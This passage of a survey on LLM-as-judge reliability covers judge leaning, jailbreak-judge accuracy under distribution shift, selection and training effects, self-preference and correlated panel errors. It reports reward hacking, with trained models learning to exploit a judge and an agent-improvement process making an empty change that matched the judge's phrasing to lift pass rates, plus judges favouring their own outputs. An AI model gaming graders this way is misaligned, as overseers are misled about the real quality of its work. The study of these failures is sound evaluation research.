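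*SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% of the errors made by its three best small judges came from accepting wrong answers. That share alone doesn't show that the judges lean toward approval, because it also depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

The reference labels can also be too strict. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 59 of 400 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The researchers examined similar disagreements between the checker and GPT-5.5, and found that about 68% came from correct answers the checker couldn't recognise or from faulty reference answers. A strong judge can therefore look lenient for accepting correct answers that were labelled wrong.

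### Why the direction depends on the question

Over-flagging and over-approval are both false positives, because the judge answers yes when the correct answer is no. But a judge that over-flags is too strict with the text, while one that over-approves is too lenient.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a simple model of this leaning. With probability P_c the judge gives the right answer, and otherwise it guesses, saying "yes" with probability P₊ whatever the truth. Its error rates are then

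false-positive rate = (1 − P_c) · P₊

miss rate = (1 − P_c) · (1 − P₊)

Adding the two gives 1 − P_c, so P_c equals Youden's J. Dividing the first by the sum gives the leaning:

P₊ = false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + miss rate)

A value of 0.5 means no leaning, and a value near 1 means nearly all the guesses are "yes". The table shows the formula's values for results from this section.

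| Judge | "Yes" means | False-positive rate | Miss rate | P₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Unsafe | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Unsafe | 9.7% | 19.4% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.12 |
| Eight judges on MATH-500 | Correct | 50.7% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on code feedback | Valid | 46.5% | 16.2% | 0.74 |
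| AceMath-7B-RM | Correct | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.05 |

Real judges' mistakes cluster on particular kinds of text and aren't random guesses. The formula is still useful for comparing studies that report different rates, and it shows that judges don't all lean towards "yes", or towards approval.

What the judge has to find probably explains much of the difference. To reject a solution, it has to find a mistake, and if it overlooks the mistake, the solution looks fine. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), the researchers examined 17 cases where their proof checker disagreed with GPT-5.4. The checker was wrong in 13, and in 10 of those it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. (Mistakes that GPT-5.4 shared wouldn't have come to light.)

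A safety judge can flag a harmless text because of a single alarming feature. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a sentence from Hu's benchmark in which someone said that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. A judge can also miss a harmful text because it has no such feature. OLMo-2-7B passed a statement with no slurs or swear words that said disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

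A judge may be too strict on factual claims because it can compare them with what it has already learned. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) had two small models, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, decide whether to accept new claims. They rejected many true claims along with the false ones, and most of their errors were of this kind.

Models are also too strict when they write a program to do the checking. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to decide whether an agent had completed its task. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. A program tests for specific conditions, so it can easily reject a valid solution that its author didn't anticipate.

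These explanations fit the results, but the studies used different models, prompts and cutoffs as well as different questions. A developer can test a particular judge more directly by asking both "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer incorrect?" about the same labelled outputs. A judge biased towards accepting answers will accept wrong ones under both wordings. A judge biased towards saying "yes" will accept too many answers under the first wording and reject too many under the second.

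## Does a judge stay accurate when the outputs change?

A judge's accuracy on one set of outputs may not hold on another. HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, comes with a fine-tuned judge that decides whether a response complies with the request. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that this judge matched human labels on 90% of the 596 responses in HarmBench's validation set. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured 83% on 100 responses from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found a group of responses on which the judge's accuracy was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

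A distribution shift is a difference between the outputs a judge was tested on and those it later classifies. Part of the fall to 45% comes from such shifts, and the rest comes from how the researchers chose which responses to label.

### Three kinds of shift

Schwinn and colleagues distinguish changes in outputs that come from the input, the target model and the topic. A jailbreak (an input designed to get past a model's safety training) can produce garbled text unlike anything in the judge's training data. A new target model may write in a different style. Some topics are also harder to judge. For example, subtle propaganda is probably harder to recognise than explicit violence.

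The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, either directly or through one of four automated jailbreak methods. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, or "positive", even if the instructions in the response wouldn't have worked. The judges Aegis Guard, the HarmBench judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3 classified the same responses. To compare inputs and target models, the researchers used 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination.

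| What changed | Example of the effect |
|---|---|
| Input | On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the jailbreak method. |
| Target model | On direct requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. |
| Topic | The judges' average accuracy was 57% over all 100 requests and 70% over the easiest 41. (A caption gives the first figure as 53%.) |

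The shifts also interacted. Direct requests were among the hardest inputs to judge when Llama answered them, but considerably easier when Gemma did. A developer therefore can't test each change separately and add up the losses. Changing the cutoff wouldn't have helped much, because most of the AUCs were close to 0.5.

### A sample of hard cases

People labelled only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored above 0.5, because most jailbreak attempts fail and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. The sample therefore left out the easy refusals, and StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless response in it. These results don't show that judges are no better than a coin flip in general.

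A judge can be accurate overall and still do badly on a sample of responses that another judge flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a first judge wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A second judge catches 90% of the harmful responses and also flags 90 harmless ones, 72 of which the first judge also flagged. The second judge is right on 90% of all the responses, but on only 20% of the 90 harmless ones that the first judge flagged. On a sample of responses flagged by the first judge, half of them harmful, the second judge's accuracy would be about 55%, and its AUC would fall too.

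The sample also provides little evidence about misses, because it excludes every harmful response that StrongREJECT scored at 0.5 or below, and nobody knows how many of those the four judges would have caught.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, or 22% and 78%. It prints the percentages swapped, but it also reports that higher ratings were rarer, which fits the counts. So only about one in five of the labelled responses that StrongREJECT had flagged was harmful. This share depends on how many responses came from each jailbreak method, so it isn't StrongREJECT's precision in general.

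Flagged responses are the right ones to label when checking published success rates. Researchers usually count a jailbreak as successful if the judge flags at least one response to a request, so false alarms directly raise the rate. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision, a rough form of the corrections in a later section. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate but the lowest adjusted rate. Schwinn and colleagues have stronger evidence that judges inflate success rates than that judges perform at chance.

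### When the target model improves

Singh, Xu and colleagues (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, 2025) trained judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models, such as Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on answers from stronger ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B. The judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair written by a single model. On difficult mathematics questions, accuracy fell for every combination of three base models and three training methods.

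The judges consistently became more accurate when retrained on the stronger models' answers, so unfamiliar answers were part of the problem. The stronger models' mistakes may also have been harder to spot. The retrained judges lost little accuracy on the older answers, and some improved. All the judges did somewhat worse on questions they hadn't seen in training.

When the outputs change, a judge with a fixed cutoff may make more errors because all its scores have shifted. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested 19 reward models, which score answers, on wrong answers from two versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter version than from the 8-billion one. When each version had its own cutoff, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, about the number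 expected by chance.

The reward models had given higher scores to the larger model's answers, right or wrong, and a new cutoff corrected this. A new cutoff wouldn't correct the near-chance AUCs that Schwinn and colleagues measured. A developer who labels some of the new outputs can use the AUC to decide whether to change the judge's cutoff or replace the judge.

Programs that give only a pass or a fail have no cutoff to adjust, but their error rate can still change with the model being judged. On a set of coding problems, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna 7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

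### Tone and style

The same content can get a different verdict when its style changes. Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite the 100 JailbreakBench responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. When people labelled the rewritten responses, at least 99% of the labels matched the originals. Bullet points changed each judge's accuracy by no more than two percentage points, but stories had a larger effect:

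| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original → story | Harmless responses flagged: original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

For the first three judges, misses rose and false alarms fell, as if someone had raised the cutoff. A lower cutoff for stories might catch some of the missed responses but not restore all of the lost accuracy. The HarmBench judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate fell from 0.66 to 0.50, so it also became worse at telling harmful stories from harmless ones. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points.

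Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how an apology affects judges' safety verdicts. They asked 11 judges which of two responses was safer, or whether both were equally safe. The responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favored the version with the apology by a margin of 97 percentage points. Command R favored the version without it by 49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

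A more realistic test compared responses from two models, with an apology added to all of one model's responses. The apology changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points, which could easily reverse a ranking. Making the responses longer without changing their meaning had almost no effect.

The judges in that study date from 2023 and 2024 and were choosing between texts, so the figures don't apply directly to yes/no verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, instead of asking which response is safer.

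*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers reworded or reformatted the text, yes/no verdicts on safety held up fairly well, and better than essay grades from 1 to 6. Extra spaces and blank lines often hurt reliability more than paraphrasing did. No judge was reliable on every benchmark, but most of the tests used only ten items, so one changed verdict moved a result by ten percentage points.

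People can also write text deliberately to mislead a judge, which can do far more damage than accidental differences in style.

### Picking from many outputs

Even if the target model stays the same, selecting outputs by the judge's own verdict makes errors more common among them. Suppose a judge has a 1% false-positive rate and reads 100 independent harmless responses. The chance of at least one false "yes" is

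1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

False positives matter in jailbreak tests that count a request as a success if any response to it is flagged. For example, a benchmark might make 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, and the target model might produce a harmful response to only ten of the requests. A judge that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would also flag at least one response to about 57 of the other 90 requests. The reported success rate would be 67% instead of 10%. The Best-of-N method in Schwinn and colleagues' study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

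Errors are rarely independent in practice. If the judge wrongly flagged every response to 1% of requests and made no false alarms on the rest, the chance of a false alarm on a random request would stay at 1% however many attempts there were. Most judges probably fall between this case and full independence.

If a judge's errors are independent, keeping the chance of any false "yes" at 1% over 100 attempts requires a false-positive rate of about 0.01% per response. To show with 95% confidence that a judge meets that rate, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless responses and get no false "yes".

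Developers face the same problem when they generate several answers and keep one that the judge accepts. "Positive" now means correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that if the developer picks at random from the accepted answers to a question, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

precision × chance that the judge accepts at least one answer

Extra attempts raise the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer, but they don't raise its precision. Suppose the target model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge's precision is then 51%. The developer gets a correct answer 9.5% of the time with one attempt, 45% with ten and 51% with 100. By then the target model has almost certainly produced a correct answer, but the judge can't reliably pick it out. On a harder question, which the model answers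 correctly only 1% of the time, the developer gets a correct answer at most 9% of the time, however many attempts the model makes.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this pattern in mathematics by having human experts check answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. They grouped the questions by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer.

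| Attempts needed | Accepted answers that experts found wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

Two language models that checked the same answers found far fewer errors. They rejected 24% and 13% in the last group, so checking selected answers with another model can miss many mistakes.

Choosing the answer with the highest score can work better than choosing at random among accepted answers, depending on how accurate the judge's highest scores are. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models gave a correct answer on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for selection by yes/no verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, while selection based on a single yes/no verdict per answer reached 46% to 49%.

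The best cutoff also depends on the number of attempts. When a software agent made one attempt at each task, rejecting code changes that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct changes and there was no other attempt to use instead. The paper's planning method therefore used no cutoff for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

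### Training against a judge

Training repeats this selection many times. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked how a judge's errors changed during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with a reward based on the judge's yes/no verdicts on a list of criteria. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same responses but did not affect the reward.

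With GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and counted a verdict as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
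| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The percentages start high partly because a verdict that has just changed to "yes" is more likely to be wrong than a typical "yes". Their rise during training is better evidence that the target model was learning to exploit the judge.

The panel consists of models, so it may be wrong too. But results on HealthBench, which also uses a model grader, followed the same pattern. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

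Training mostly made the judge's existing kinds of mistakes more frequent. Of the credits the judge gave wrongly, 36% were for responses that met only part of a criterion, 35% for things the response had only implied, and 29% for loosely related points. These proportions barely changed during training and were similar for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other judge. Splitting compound criteria and stating whether implied content counts might therefore reduce the first two kinds of error.

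The stronger judge gave better verdicts, but training with it didn't guarantee better responses. Models that compared responses without seeing the criteria still preferred the original Qwen model's responses to the trained model's. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The criteria mostly rewarded responses for including things, so a response could gain points while getting worse in ways the criteria didn't cover.

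*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar divergence with judges based on Qwen3-1.7B. All the trained models eventually earned very high rewards from their training judge, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Those scores fell less when the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict.

A model can exploit a judge even if the model's weights don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how an automated process for improving agents made an empty change that matched the judge's phrasing, and the measured pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

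### Keeping the measurements current

Developers can start by testing the judge on altered versions of their own outputs. Dev and colleagues released software that generates these tests. It changes an output's wording, layout or length to see whether the verdict stays the same, and changes its substance to see whether the verdict flips. People need to check the generated tests. For one benchmark of agents' work, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records that were supposed to contain a violation. On the finished records, three judges each gave the right verdict for 14 of the 16, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 11.

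The test should also include outputs that didn't influence the judge's prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, researchers adjusted a judge prompt until it matched human labels on 80% of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9%. If each project counted once and the first 15 verdicts stayed the same, the prompt matched the labels on 16 of the 39 new projects, or 41%.

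Schwinn and colleagues released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 difficult responses for comparing judges. They selected responses that at most one of their four judges had classified correctly, so accuracy on this set can't be used to estimate ordinary error rates.

When the judge's verdict decides which outputs to keep, people should label a random sample of the kept outputs, because an earlier test on unselected outputs can't show how many of the kept ones are wrong. If 20 of 100 labeled outputs are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. People need to repeat this at several checkpoints during training, because the error rate can rise.

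Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request before counting a jailbreak as successful. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 71%. But a request that repeatedly produces harmless text the judge mistakes for harmful will also yield five flags, so a person should still check some of the flagged responses.

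A benchmark can also drop the items that judges can't classify reliably. ReliableBench, by Schwinn and colleagues, keeps only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. The judges' 70% accuracy on these requests was measured with the same labels used to select them, so it may be lower on new responses. Dropping items also changes what the benchmark measures. If judges recognise explicit violence but not subtle propaganda, removing the hard requests leaves subtle propaganda untested unless people assess those responses themselves.

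## Do judges favour their own outputs or share each other's mistakes?

A judge can compare target models fairly only if it makes mistakes at about the same rate on each model's outputs. This may not hold when the judge wrote some of the outputs or belongs to the same family as a target model (related models from one developer, such as Google's Gemma 3 models). Suppose two models each fail 10% of a set of tests. A judge that wrongly passes 38% of the first model's failures and 2% of the second's would report failure rates of 6.2% and 9.8%, even if it made no other mistakes. A panel of judges could reduce this bias, but only if its members make different mistakes.

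### Measuring self-preference

A judge that passes most of its own outputs isn't necessarily biased, because the outputs may be good. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore count only the criteria that an output fails. "Positive" here means that the output meets the criterion, so passing a failure is a false positive. The self-preference ratio is

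false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs / average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs

Unrelated models are those outside the judge's family. A lenient judge still has a ratio of 1 if it is equally lenient with every model.

Twelve models answered the questions in three benchmarks and then judged one another's answers. A program supplies the correct verdicts for IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "no commas", and for LiveCodeBench, which tests code. The judge can't run the code, so it must work out whether the code would pass each test. HealthBench has no such program, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. The table gives the ratios for six of the judges, with 95% intervals.

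| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
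| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

Two of the 12 judges had an interval entirely above 1 on IFEval, eight on LiveCodeBench and six on HealthBench, meaning they were more lenient with their own answers than with other models'. Four others had an interval entirely below 1 on HealthBench, so they were stricter with their own answers.

### How GPT-5 got a ratio of 20

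GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% accurate, but its false-positive rate was about 20 times as high for its own code as for unrelated models' code. It wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests its own code failed, or 38%. Unrelated models' code failed 17,722 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 252 of them. Its false-positive rate averaged 1.9% across those models. The ratio is so large mainly because GPT-5 made so few of these mistakes on other models' code.

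The effect on benchmark scores is much smaller. Each model's code faced 5,685 tests, so the 128 mistakes would raise GPT-5's measured pass rate by 2.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 points for the average unrelated model. These figures leave out the tests that GPT-5 wrongly marked as failed. A less accurate judge can distort scores far more, even if its ratio is small. Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of only 1.17, but it wrongly passed 2,300 of the 2,905 tests that its own code failed, which would add 40 points to its pass rate.

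The interval for GPT-5 is probably too narrow, because Pombal and colleagues resampled individual verdicts as if they were independent. One error about what a program does may lead a judge to wrong verdicts on many of that program's tests. Each problem has about 32 tests, so 337 failures is the number of tests in ten or eleven problems.

On IFEval, GPT-5 wrongly passed 7 of its own 32 failures, or 22%, compared with an average of 15% for unrelated models, a ratio of 1.47. With two fewer mistakes, the ratio would have been 1.05. The data are compatible with no self-preference, moderate self-preference, and GPT-5 being stricter on itself.

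GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot, because it writes better code than most of the other models. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both models' code failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95% interval 3.1–12.8), 7.1 against GPT-OSS-120B (3.9–23.5) and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B (6.5–39.0). Difficulty therefore seems to explain only part of the ratio of 20.

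A model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it the same way when judging the code, and so pass its own mistakes without favouring its own work. The results for model families fit this explanation. GPT-OSS-120B passed GPT-5's failures 9.0 times as readily as those of unrelated models, and its own failures 6.0 times as readily. However, this could also be because GPT-5's mistakes are subtle.

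Some evidence suggests that judges are also more lenient towards outputs they recognise as their own. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On IFEval, the difference was small (1.16 versus 1.09). Outputs that a judge recognises may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that recognition causes the leniency.

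On HealthBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of unrelated models' failures. After adjusting for its general leniency, it scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models. For Gemma 3 4B, the excess was 10.9 points. These figures depend on the five-judge vote being right, since any good point in its own answer that only GPT-5 noticed counts as self-preference. The ratio of GPT-5's two error rates rose from 1.54 to 1.67 when Pombal and colleagues left its model family out of the vote, and fell to 1.38 when they compared it only with models of similar quality.

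### Replacing the judge's answer with an equally bad one

Earlier studies often asked a judge to choose between its own answer and another model's. If the judge picked its own wrong answer, researchers counted that as self-preference. But a judge that couldn't answer the question correctly may also fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies with an extra control. When the judge's own answer was the worse one, they replaced it with another model's equally bad answer and asked the judge to choose again. Self-preference is the difference between the two probabilities:

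P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks another model's bad answer)

On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%. It gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more, so its apparent self-preference was just poor judgement. On open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5 7B picked its own worse answers with a probability of 37.6%, but only 4.9 points of that remained after controlling for how it judged other models' answers. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained.

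About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Most of the models are old, and the judges chose between answers rather than giving yes/no verdicts. Still, this control is a good standard for any claim of self-preference. Pombal and colleagues made a similar comparison, using tests that two models both failed, and GPT-5 still showed a clear effect.

### Studies that found no effect

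Lin found no sign of family preference when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded their own and each other's examination answers. The Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average of 87.4% of full marks and Sonnet's 88.6%. The Sonnet judges gave Luna's answers 86.1% and Sonnet's 86.4%. Both scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, but the gap was larger with the Luna judges, which is the opposite of what family preference would produce. With only one model per family, the experiment can't separate preference for a family from preference for a particular model.

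In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chose between a model's description and a person's. Żatuchin estimated how much more often a model chose its own text than expected, given how often all the models chose that text and how often that model chose model-written text in general.

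Over 21,828 choices, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point effect but could easily have missed a 2-point effect. However, the models all strongly preferred text written by models. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over a person's 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

### Medical answers ranked by their authors

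*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest consistent preference among judges for their own answers. Eight models answered 620 questions that physicians had asked in their work, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it (95% interval 1.18–1.26). All eight judges favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

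To tell whether a judge favours its own answers, it is better to compare its ranking of them with other judges' rankings than to count how often it prefers them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also considered them the best, and its bias was less than one place. Ranks and scores can also give opposite results. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answers low scores and other models' answers even lower ones.

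Hiding the authors' names didn't prevent the bias. On 200 questions that the judges ranked both ways, the bias was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them, perhaps because the names made the judges slightly more careful. Removing the grading criteria also made little difference, with a bias of 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions.

Ansari and colleagues had no physicians' rankings for comparison, so they can't say which judges were right. A model that gives extra weight to caution would write cautious answers and rank them highly. This would count as self-preference even if physicians agreed with its rankings.

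### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judges were given. Lin's judges had official answers to most of the questions, so they didn't need to rely on their own understanding. On LiveCodeBench, a judge that had misunderstood a problem could make the same mistake twice. The medical judges had only general criteria, such as accuracy and usefulness, so each model could apply its own standard for a good answer.

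Żatuchin's analysis of a second dataset supports this explanation. In that dataset, models chose between a retrieved passage and one that they or another model had written to answer the question. Models favoured their own passages by 14.8 points (95% interval 0.1–29.6). Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage repeats the answer the model would already give, so the experiment can't separate a preference for its own text from agreement with the content. The product descriptions were all based on the same facts, so they differed mostly in style.

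The studies also measure different quantities. Pombal and colleagues look only at failures, while Lin averages over all answers. GPT-5's ratio of 20 corresponds to about two points on its pass rate, which would be hard to see with Lin's 24 questions. Ranking, by contrast, can make a slight preference look large. In the medical study, five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, so a small preference could move an answer past several others.

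The models also differ. The GPT judges had the largest bias in the studies by Pombal and colleagues and by Ansari and colleagues, whereas Żatuchin's five models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a particular judge has this bias, or that it doesn't. They can check by comparing the judge's false-positive rates on human-labelled failures from its own family and from other models, with enough failures in each group to avoid GPT-5's problem on IFEval.

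### What correlated errors do to a vote

Developers often combine judges from different model families, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. A majority of three judges that each err independently 10% of the time is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always err on the same outputs, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the two extra judges add nothing. If they all give the same verdict, right or wrong, on 39% of outputs and err independently on the rest, the correlation between their errors is 0.39 and the majority is wrong 5.6% of the time.

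That correlation is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine judges from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli expresses the result as a number of effective votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors:

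effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *φ*)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges couldn't raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6, if the average correlation stayed the same. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

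The table compares the panel's majority vote with its most accurate member on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that Kohli estimated the panel had lost to correlated errors.

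Kohli's comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because a developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best. The average judge was about 67.5% accurate on MNLI, so a developer who picked one at random would on average do 4.5 points worse than the panel. Earlier work could find that panels beat single judges because, according to Kohli, it compared them with the average judge. People also often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the shared mistakes may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

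### Do different families help?

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026), twelve models answered true/false questions based on medical examinations, such as whether a given option was the correct answer. The correlation between models' errors was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families.

These aren't directly comparable with Kohli's 0.39. In Turkmen and colleagues' model, each judge has a hidden score, partly shared with the other judges and partly its own, and errs when the score falls below a threshold. The correlations are between the hidden scores, and they are higher than the correlations between the errors themselves. As a panel grows, the individual parts average out but the shared part remains. If every judge has an error rate of *e* and every pair has a hidden correlation of *ρ*, the panel's error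 rate can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges with a 10% error rate, the limit is 7.0% when *ρ* is 0.75, as within a family, and 2.8% when it is 0.45, as between families. An unlimited number of judges from different families would therefore do no better than three independent ones.

Accounting for correlation when choosing a panel reduced errors only slightly. The best panel chosen this way had five models from four developers and an error rate of 16.3%. A panel of the five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, had an error rate of 17.0%, about the same as the best single model. A selection method that put too much weight on avoiding similar models added weak ones early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

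Extra judges may be even less useful when there is an official answer to check against. Lin found that panels of two judges were, on average, as reliable as panels of six. The less reliable pairs improved when more judges were added, so a second judge mainly protects against having chosen a poor first one.

### Panels and self-preference

Panels are better at reducing self-preference than at removing shared mistakes. With five judges, one biased vote can change the majority only when the other four split evenly. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judge from each of five model families, including GPT-5. The ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 20 with GPT-5 alone to 4.2 (95% interval 3.6–4.7) with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs, it fell from 1.8 to 1.3.

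GPT-5's own vote can't easily explain the remaining ratio of 4.2, because at least two unrelated judges had to agree with it. More likely, GPT-5's failures are subtle enough to fool other models too. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes on tests that every model's code had failed, where agreement beyond chance can only come from shared errors. Adding judges from more model families wouldn't necessarily correct these errors.

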